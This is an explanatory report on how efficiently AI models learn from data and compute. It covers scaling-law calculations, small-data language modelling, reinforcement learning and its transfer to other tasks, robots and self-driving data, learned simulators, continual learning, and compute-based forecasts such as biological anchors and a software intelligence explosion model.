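Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain probably has at least 15 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters. The scaling law gives an estimate of how much of the gap this could explain. In that formula, the error above the unavoidable minimum is

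A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer can make a model 1 percent larger and use 1 percent less text at the same cost. This lowers the first term by about α percent and raises the second by about β percent. At the best balance the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The first term is then β/α times the second, and the total error is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. For an infinitely large model, the first term disappears. It reaches the same error with a smaller amount of text, D′, when

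B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

which gives a saving of

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

An infinitely large model would need 8.5 times less text with the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), and 7 times less with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. Patel rounds the figure to 10. He thinks people need thousands to millions of times less data than models, so he concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

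The calculation assumes a model with the best balance of size and training text, but many developers train small models on far more text than that. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model could match Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, or 166 times fewer. A balanced model with 34 billion parameters would need 23 times fewer. Part of the gap between people and models therefore reflects a preference for models that are cheap to run. But even 90 billion tokens is several hundred times what a person gets.

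Equal prediction error is also a poor standard for comparing models with people. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, though people are far more capable. The formula can show how much less text a larger model would need to reach the same error, but not how much text a model needs to match a person.

The formula also fails when text is scarce and the model has to reread it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million different tokens, with many repeats. Under the usual formula, extra text should lower the error by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In the experiments, it helped large models more. The researchers propose a formula that links the two terms:

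L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of different tokens, and ρ controls how sharply the limit on learning shifts between size and text. After fitting both formulas to the smaller datasets, the researchers predicted the results for 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 with the new formula and 0.031 with the old one.

Patel's factor of 10 therefore may not apply to a learner with little data, but the new formula does not necessarily make size more valuable. In a simpler version with ρ = 1, the same derivation gives only about a 2-fold saving. That version fits the experiments better than the usual formula, though not as well as the full one. A smaller ρ would give a larger saving.

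Kim and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly. When they penalized large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual, larger models kept learning more from the same 200 million tokens, but the loss approached a floor of 3.43. Their fitted curve puts a model with 1.4 billion parameters within 0.04 of that floor, so even an infinitely large model trained this way would hardly do better. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each beat the floor. These results support Patel's view that size alone cannot close the gap, at least with this kind of training.

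### Buying data efficiency with compute

The same researchers found a larger saving in mathematics. They trained several models repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged their predictions. The combination outperformed a model trained in the usual way on the full collection of 73 billion tokens, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of that gain comes from training on the same text repeatedly. Training and running several models takes extra compute, but distilling them into one can reduce the compute needed to run them. In their tests on web text, a single 300-million-parameter model distilled from eight models kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging them.

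Xu and colleagues trained models to predict each passage twice, once as written and once with random words hidden. This discourages a model from memorizing details and helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but each training step requires more compute. Their largest model improved from 45 to 55 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing gets 50 percent.

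Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, creates new training text from existing documents. A program finds pairs of documents on similar subjects, and a model learns to write one from the other. That model then writes new documents for the final model to train on. In tests with up to a trillion training tokens, the method produced up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. Finding the pairs, training the first model and generating the documents all take extra compute.

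Training first on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, might save both data and compute. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict these patterns before it saw any language. Starting with about 160 million tokens of patterns made later training on text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

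In a later study, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Beinborn (2026) also found that training on cellular automata, music and artificial grammars lowered prediction error. But it did not reliably improve results on language tests, and it was less efficient than training on more language data. Non-language data may give a model a better starting point without teaching it much that it can use.

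### What models learn from a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge's two English tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words of training data, and since 2025 a model may train on them about ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules do not limit compute, measured in FLOP. In 2025 Charpentier and colleagues found little relation between compute and scores in either track, so larger compute budgets alone do not seem to be enough to win.

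 In 2025 Charpentier and colleagues found little relation between compute and scores in either track, so larger budgets alone do not seem to win.

A model can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded this from the first contest, but add that the models do not learn in a humanlike way. In 2025, some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. These models did worse than both Llama and people on broader tests of language understanding.

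Progress from year to year is uneven. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry of 2025 scored 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 that the organizers got with a winning 2024 design. In the 10-million-word track, the winner's 58.3 narrowly beat the organizers' 57.3.

The model in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) led the 10-million-word track on September 8, 2026, with an overall score of 42.25, ahead of the best rival's 41.80. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the model and ran the experiments. The leading entries chose the grammatical sentence 67 to 73 percent of the time, but scored 36 to 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5. These models had learned some grammar but almost no physical common sense, which a child can get from handling things.

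Some entries also get help that the word limit does not count. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes a model whose developers used a large language model to summarize and translate the training text. It ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. As with distillation, the small model needed less data partly because a larger one had already been trained on a large amount of text.

### A huge model trained on very little text

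*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the writer Gwern, proposes training a model roughly the size of the brain on about as many words as a child encounters, or about 100 million. The model would have more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion. The training step size would repeatedly rise to an unusually high level and fall again.

The idea builds on an effect called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic problems may first memorize the answers and fail on new problems. If training continues long enough, it sometimes finds a general method that solves them. Gwern suspects that ordinary language models get stuck at the memorizing stage. Large steps might move a model away from a memorized solution, and a huge number of parameters might give it more routes to a general one.

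The computation would be feasible. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on one pass through 100 million words takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of what GPT-3 used. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At 2 bytes each, the parameters alone would fill 2,500 H100 chips, and training needs several times more space. Finding training settings that work could also take many failed runs.

The experiments by Kim and colleagues offer some support for Gwern's proposal. Very large models learned better from scarce text once the researchers controlled memorization, but the benefit of size soon leveled off. The experiments did not test the whole proposal, because the training did not use Gwern's repeated large steps.

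Gwern expects such a model to score poorly on standard tests until late in training, which makes a failed run hard to interpret. He therefore suggests starting with small models and the hardest 0.1 percent of arithmetic problems. If he is right, the new method should improve faster on those problems with more training, even while its average score is worse.

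## Whether the gains carry over beyond text

Most measurements so far come from models that predict text or answer written questions. Much of what people use intelligence for, such as driving or repairing a boiler, involves more than text, so it matters whether the efficiency gains carry over to other kinds of tasks.

A gain can carry over in three ways. A method may work on another kind of problem when researchers train a new model for it. A trained model may do better at tasks that nobody trained it for. Another field may progress at the same rate, whatever methods it uses. Each can happen without the others. For example, the Transformer works well for images, but a Transformer trained only on text cannot recognize a photograph.

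Image recognition offers the clearest comparison of rates. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that effective compute in that field doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. The 2024 study of language models estimated 2.7-fold. The match is encouraging, but Besiroglu worked on both studies and they use similar statistics. Both also cover only the period before developers began training models to reason at length.

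### Learning from checked answers

The newest large gain in language models comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure. A model with 8 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, writing up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. It then calculates

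advantage = reward − average reward for the same problem

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

A model gets very little information from a long attempt that is judged only as right or wrong. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token of ordinary text gives a model about 3 bits of new information during most of pretraining. A verdict of right or wrong gives at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 percent, the average is 0.08 bits. A model therefore gets about 30,000 bits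 from reading 10,000 tokens of text, but at most 1 bit from writing an attempt of the same length.

A model also takes longer to produce an attempt than to read existing text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model has to write these one at a time, fetching its parameters from memory for each, whereas it can process existing text all at once. A FLOP count misses much of this extra time because the chips spend it waiting for memory.

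But some bits are more useful than others. Most of the information in a web page concerns its writer's choice of words, while the verdict concerns the one thing the developer wants to improve. A model that can already try four approaches to a problem needs only 2 bits to learn which one works.

### Why the starting model matters

The procedure works only if the model sometimes succeeds. When all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all 16 succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

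1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

When its success rate is 1 percent, the model learns from about 15 percent of problems, but at 0.01 percent it learns from only one in 625.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measures this dependence in chess, where small models can play reasonably well. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then taught the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and rewarded them for solving puzzles with every move correct.

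Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the error after pretraining predicted the final ranking almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the compute budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew.

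A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern. The chess models used a vocabulary of 81 symbols and no ordinary language, so their results are good evidence that the method carries over beyond text. But chess is a fairly easy case, because it has exact rules and every puzzle has a known solution.

### As large a gain as the Transformer

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much this kind of training helped when it was new. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's older models. They used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which they assumed was built on GPT-4o. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Other pairs of models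 and two mathematics tests gave gains between 1-fold and 100-fold, centered on about 10-fold. The extra training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

Epoch AI describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. This claim holds when compared with the 7.9-fold to 29-fold gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models. Reasoning looks much smaller next to the 352-fold gain they estimated for 2023 compute budgets, though they measured prediction error, not test scores.

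The 10-fold figure also includes the benefit of letting the model think for longer when it runs. Ho and Berg tried to separate this benefit from that of training by using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which works with or without extended thinking. Training and extended thinking seemed to contribute about equally. But even without extended thinking, the new model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the same models at equal output length and found only a small gain from training alone. In his view, training helped mainly by letting the model make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. His comparison is the fairer test of what training added, though it covers only one pair of models.

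Reasoning helped with more than mathematics. Epoch AI found gains of more than 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks it checked, and essentially no improvement on about a tenth. That tenth included guessing where a photograph was taken. Creative writing barely improved either. Some other tests that use images did improve, so images alone don't explain the lack of improvement. A better explanation is that developers can check a mathematical answer far more easily than a short story. Benchmarks also tend to have checkable answers, so a survey of them probably makes the gains look broader than they are in ordinary work.

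### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find out whether developers can predict the results of this training. They fitted the share of new problems the model solves, R, to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run closely predicted the second half.

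The ceiling depends on the method. With one common recipe it was 0.52, and it rose to 0.61 when the researchers calculated the model's final layer with more precise numbers. Before this change, the programs that generate the attempts and those that adjust the parameters had calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training is very sensitive to such errors. Other changes mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, as also happens in pretraining.

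A larger starting model helped more than any of these changes. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports the same advantage for larger models across sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but it leveled off among the largest. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* reported that each tenfold increase in training steps raised a commercial model's scores on its training tasks by about the same amount. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not trained on.

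Ord is much less optimistic about the compute required. In charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, raising a score on competition mathematics from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times as much compute per answer, or about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because it started as a tiny part of that total. When reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9 percent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

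In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before further jumps became too expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that his scaling data is thin and that the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly. The first objection is strong, because the 10,000-fold figure depends on a few charts from one company and one kind of test. Khatri and colleagues also found that better recipes change both the slope and the ceiling of the scaling curve, so a ratio measured on o1 may not apply to later models. Leading models have improved greatly since Ord wrote, but their developers do not publish enough to show how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning and how much from better methods.

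The same lack of data makes it unclear whether the gain grows with scale. The results in chess and the comparison of model sizes fit Forethought's expectation that the method works better in larger models, but they do not measure its compute-equivalent gain at each scale. Epoch AI's 10-fold estimate comes from models of roughly one generation. If the gain were 2-fold for a small model and 50-fold for a very large one, much of the new method's apparent benefit would again come from scale.

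### Whether skill in mathematics spreads

A developer would save a great deal if a model trained on mathematics also became better at law or planning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then evaluated them in other areas, including coding, science and planning.

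Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all of its other abilities. When the researchers instead trained the models to imitate 40,000 written solutions, Gemma got worse at every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse at many, but on graduate-level science questions it did better than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to harm other abilities less than imitation does, as earlier studies also found, but it does not reliably improve them.

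Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. On one coding question, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model usually switched to a faster search through sorted lists. The original model might still have found that method in a few hundred more attempts.

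This fits the researchers' explanation, in which training mainly changes how often the model chooses each strategy it already has. If training on mathematics rewards a strategy, the model uses it more often everywhere, which helps on tasks that need that strategy and hurts on tasks that need a neglected one. The results also depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. In mathematics, the trained models usually did better than the originals with one attempt but worse with 1,024, because they had stopped trying some unusual approaches. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, Qwen's score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024, although its training had included no planning puzzles.

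The chess results were similarly mixed. On easy puzzles, training strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened a correct move that the model had given less than a 5 percent chance, but it also strengthened many wrong moves.

Rates of improvement also carry over poorly from one domain to another. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to predict the next 150. The predictions held up for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

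These experiments used models of 12 and 14 billion parameters and fairly short training. Leading companies train far larger models on many kinds of tasks at once, so their models may transfer skills better. Their training may also simply have included more of the tasks that outsiders use to test for transfer.

### Predictable progress in games

Before language models, researchers used reinforcement learning mainly for games and robots. In those fields it has lacked the reliable scaling laws that guide pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) looked for such laws in two video games, the shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax.

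Game scores are hard to extrapolate because a player may improve for a long time before reaching the next large reward. The Google DeepMind researchers therefore compared every pair of trained programs on the same set of levels, counting the higher score on each level as a win. They used these wins to calculate Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, a program trained with ten times the compute of its opponent would win about four levels in five.

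The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.44 in one game and C^0.43 in the other, close to the exponent of 0.5 in the Chinchilla rule for language. The researchers used these laws to plan a run of 10^19 FLOP, about 1/30,000 of what GPT-3 used, and set a record of 54 percent on Craftax.

So planning large runs from small ones worked in two games, but it may not work in every game, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment. In one range of compute in Craftax, the best model size shrank as compute grew. They connect this to a known problem in which the skills a program already has determine what it experiences, so it gets little practice at the skills it lacks. A language model in pretraining does not have this problem, because its text stays the same whatever it has learned.

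### Robots

Robots are a harder test because experience is slow to collect and a failed attempt can break something. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that hardware is not what holds robots back, because a person can learn within hours to do useful work with an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control. He writes that developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, yet robots still cannot carry out complex, open-ended tasks on their own.

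The comparison does show that existing machines can do more than their software can make them do. It is a less fair test of learning speed, because the operator has handled objects for decades.

Pretrained models help close part of this gap. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that models for controlling robots have benefited greatly from pretraining on other data, including language. A model trained on text and pictures of kitchens does not have to learn from robot data what a mug is or where people keep it, but it still has to learn how hard to grip one.

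In the other direction, Gwern argues that training on robot data has so far given "zero transfer to other tasks", citing Gato, a small DeepMind model from 2022 that learned text, games and robot control together. If that is generally true, it weakens the idea that language models lack common sense because they have no bodies. But one small model is limited evidence. Robot data is also scarce and repetitive compared with web text, so a modest benefit could easily disappear in a model that learned mostly from other sources.

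Rates of progress in robotics are difficult to compare with those in language. Research groups use different machines, rooms and tasks, so there is no long series of robots with known training compute and scores on a common test. A robotics company can use a better optimizer or a more efficient network as soon as someone publishes it, but a 10-fold saving in compute does little to speed up a company that mainly lacks training demonstrations.

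### Twenty hours and ten billion miles

The most quoted comparison between human and machine learning is driving. Patel estimates that a teenager practices for about 20 hours, which is 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, 450,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, 17 million times as far as the teenager.

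These ratios exaggerate the difference, partly because the teenager has had 16 years to learn how objects and people move. Patel allows for this and still finds that the companies needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A 16-year-old has been awake for nearly 90,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total mileage comes to about 330 million hours, or 3,700 times as many, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's comes to 9 million hours, only about 100 times as many.

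Miles driven are also a poor measure of training data. A working system keeps adding miles whether or not it learns from them, and most are uneventful. A robotaxi also has to meet a much higher standard than a teenager with 20 hours of practice, who is still a beginner. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

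Part of the remaining gap may come from the size of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, while a single server for large language models may have 1,128 gigabytes. Even with no other software in memory, 16 gigabytes can hold at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The human cortex has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses.

If driving follows a scaling law like the one for text, a model this small needs far more data than a larger one to reach a given error, and some of its error will remain however much data it gets. Fleets would then seem to improve slowly as they collect data, even if their training methods were good. But nobody has published the law's constants for driving, and Waymo's safety record suggests that a computer small enough for a car can drive well in the places where Waymo operates.

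The limit applies only to the model that steers. Developers can train much larger models in data centers and use them to teach the small one. Waymo has built a driving simulator from Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that was trained on other material and generates interactive video worlds. The simulator produces camera and laser-scanner readings for situations Waymo's cars have rarely met.

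### Practicing in a learned simulator

Programs that learn by trial and error can need far more practice than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then played against versions of itself for roughly 13,300 years of game time. A person can become competitive in less than a year.

A learned simulator, often called a world model, can replace much of that practice. The program first records its observations and actions, along with the result and reward that followed each action. A network learns from these records to predict the next observation and reward for any action. The program can then try out actions in the simulator and learn from the predicted results. If the predictions are good, a mistake wastes only some computation.

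Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed this approach in a series of programs called Dreamer. DreamerV3, from 2023, used one set of training settings for more than 150 tasks and matched or beat programs specialized for them. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. To reach them, a player has to cut wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, with few signs of progress along the way.

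Dreamer 4, from 2025, got diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practiced only inside it. Earlier programs that learned from recordings had used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse. In a separate test, the researchers gave the simulator the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, and it still learned most of what it could learn about the effects of actions from the full set. This matters for robots, because there is plenty of video of people doing things but little record of their exact movements. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, far more than a person needs to find a diamond.

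EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) also searches ahead. Before each move, it samples several possible actions, follows them forward in its learned simulator and explores the promising ones further. It also reviews old games with its improved network and learns from them again. The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 moves in each, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29.

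EfficientZero V2's scores varied widely around that average, and it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In Asterix, a game of quick reactions, it scored about 62,000 against the human's 8,500. In Private Eye, where the player must search for clues and return them, it scored 100 against the human's nearly 70,000. It did worst in games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore with some idea of what to look for, which is where prior knowledge helps people most.

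Both programs need less real experience because they compute more. A program that makes 100,000 real moves and practices 100 imagined moves for each one computes the results of 10 million imagined moves. Kim and colleagues did something similar with text when they trained several models on the same small set of tokens. The extra computation is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a robot, but wasteful when experience is easy to collect.

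This explains why developers of language models have made little use of learned simulators. They can check whether code works by running it, which is cheaper and more accurate than predicting the result with a network. They do use simulated people, for example to let a model practice talking to customers or patients. Learned simulators would help much more with tasks whose results are slow or expensive to obtain, such as laboratory experiments or business negotiations, but nobody has yet shown one that covers such a wide range of situations well enough to train a general model.

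Steven Byrnes doubts that these methods reveal much about how people learn so quickly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 40 million games against itself. If a later program needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the total of 40 million important. A person who replays a memory or plays chess in their head is usually not paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience. Others suggest that the brain runs much faster simulations unconsciously, which Byrnes finds implausible. Neither side can prove its case without a way to count a person's imagined practice.

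### Learning on the job

An employee gets better at a job by doing it, while a language model in use keeps only what fits into notes or into the text it can still see. Preserving more of that text helped GPT-6 Astra greatly on ARC-AGI-3, but a game there lasts hours at most, far less than the years a person spends in a job. A model capable of continual learning would store new experience permanently without losing older abilities.

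Patel thinks that companies can do a lot without it. Many office tasks are common enough for AI developers to train models on them in advance. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but an AI developer can spread that cost over billions of uses of the same model. He expects training in advance to fail in jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day, and he counts software engineering among them. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026.

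Many researchers expect continual learning to be added to language models. They would combine methods that already exist separately, such as learned simulators, repeated practice on stored experience, and techniques for moving information from the prompt into the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is an encouraging precedent because it became a central part of training at every leading company during 2025, while the underlying network remained a pretrained Transformer.

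Current training methods would need substantial changes, however. The standard procedure compares many attempts at the same problem. A model at work cannot send 16 versions of an email to the same client and see which gets the best reply, so it would need a good simulator or a way to learn from a single attempt. Models also forget. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a few hundred steps of training on mathematics made models worse at some other tasks, and a year of learning in one office could do more damage.

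Giving every customer a separately trained model would also be expensive, because providers would lose the saving from processing many customers' requests in one batch. They could keep most of this saving by storing each customer's changes in a small add-on to a shared model, but the add-on may not hold everything a person learns in a career.

Sutton and Byrnes think that a different design is needed, and Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is trying to build one. Byrnes says that the brain, unlike language models, learns continually and plans with a model of the world. In his view, it also does not learn by pure imitation, as a language model does when it predicts text.

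He also imagines a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. With such a program, building a self-driving car would be far easier than it has been for Waymo and Tesla. Byrnes concludes that nobody knows how to write one, since otherwise someone would have used it.

One critic replies that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 might learn to drive but be too large for a car. He gives a 60 percent chance that it could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but thinks it would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer. He agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially for learning a simulator that works in unfamiliar places, but expects them to resemble existing methods.

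Byrnes's argument is good evidence that no efficient general learner exists today. It is weaker evidence that language models cannot become one, because companies with plenty of data have had little reason to try alternatives at full scale. Whether language models can become one would greatly affect how much compute future AI needs. Methods that add continual learning to current models would probably use more computation for each experience, as Dreamer and EfficientZero do. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks a single graphics card could run a brain-like design, and he expects that the same card could also train it.

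## Forecasts that depend on efficiency

Some forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability estimate how much training compute the ability needs, how fast better methods reduce that amount, and how fast budgets grow. Changing the assumed rate at which methods improve can move the forecast date by a decade or more.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated when someone could afford to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her six "biological anchors" were guesses at the compute required, ranging from the computation one brain performs in a lifetime to the computation evolution needed to produce brains.

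Three of the six take the model's size from the brain and its training cost from a scaling law. In simplified form, with round numbers, the cheapest of them works like this:

1. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra allowed a model ten times as much, or 10^16. Such a model might have 3 × 10^14 parameters.
2. The scaling laws of 2020 suggested that training examples should grow as parameters to the power 0.8. This model is about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3, so it needs nearly 400 times as many examples, or 1.2 × 10^14.
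3. If each example takes one second of the model's thinking, training takes about 10^30 FLOP.
4. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years. At 2.5 years, it halves six times by 2035, to 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP.
5. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. If that also doubles every 2.5 years, the run costs about $2.4 billion in 2035.

The answer depends heavily on the third step. If the model has to work for 1,000 seconds before it gets feedback, the 2035 price rises to $2.4 trillion. Cotra gave weight to such cases, and her median date was about 2050, according to Epoch AI.

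Her hardware assumptions have held up well. She assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32 percent a year, which is close to the 30 percent that Epoch AI measures. She expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, which at her prices would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Software progress was much faster than Cotra assumed. Her halving time implies a 5-fold gain between 2020 and 2026, while the threefold yearly gain seen in past models implies about 730-fold. At the faster rate, the 10^30 FLOP in the example shrinks to 1.4 × 10^27 by 2026, less than three times what Grok 4 used. Cotra knew that the compute needed for image recognition had been halving about every 16 months, but she chose a slower rate, partly because researchers tune their methods to benchmarks. Epoch AI cites the blogger Scott Alexander's view that the slower rate may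 have made her date more than a decade too late. Her rate is close to Byrnes's 30 percent a year, but his figure covers only the core learning algorithm, and a forecast of affordability has to include savings from better data too.

Other assumptions were wrong in different directions. Under the later rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the model in the example would need 50 times as much data, and so more compute to train. But a model as large as the brain may be unnecessary. If all 5.3 trillion parameters that Li estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro were active, writing 50 tokens a second would take about a twentieth of the 10^16 FLOP per second that Cotra allowed.

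Cotra now works at METR and expects much faster progress. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

### Automated researchers on fixed hardware

Cotra's method treats software progress as a steady trend. A second kind of forecast assumes that this progress depends on research and that AI takes over the research. Better software would then provide more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software further, even without more chips. Writers call the runaway version of this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion.

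The model has one main parameter, the returns to software research, r. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E all the research effort so far. In suitable units,

A = E^r

Doubling the total effort therefore multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research done each month is proportional to A, because twice the efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers. Total effort then grows at a rate of E^r, and each doubling of efficiency takes

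2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. With r = 0.5, every doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress fizzles out. With r = 1, doublings arrive at a constant pace. With r = 2, each takes 71 percent as long as the last. If the first took six months, the whole infinite series would be over in about 20 months. Real progress would hit some limit first, but the calculation explains why 1 is the threshold for an explosion. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of it.

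Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of total research effort, both on a log scale, so faster measured progress means a higher r. Epoch AI credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with pointing out that existing estimates use the threefold yearly gain from the 2024 study of past models. Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold yearly gain, and he says that this correction should raise r several-fold. By his own definition of r, the increase is about twofold, since ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. That would still raise an estimate of 1 to about 2, well above the threshold.

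Scale-dependent improvements have the opposite effect. If part of the measured gain came from using old inventions in larger training runs, the formula counts progress that came from buying chips as progress made by researchers. Using experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it did historically, but only about every 13 months when compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed scale came from the switch to Transformers.

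Going from 7 months to 13 nearly halves r. Applying both corrections to an estimate of 1 gives about 1.1, which is too close to the threshold to be conclusive. The second correction also extrapolates from very small training runs and may not apply to gains from better data.

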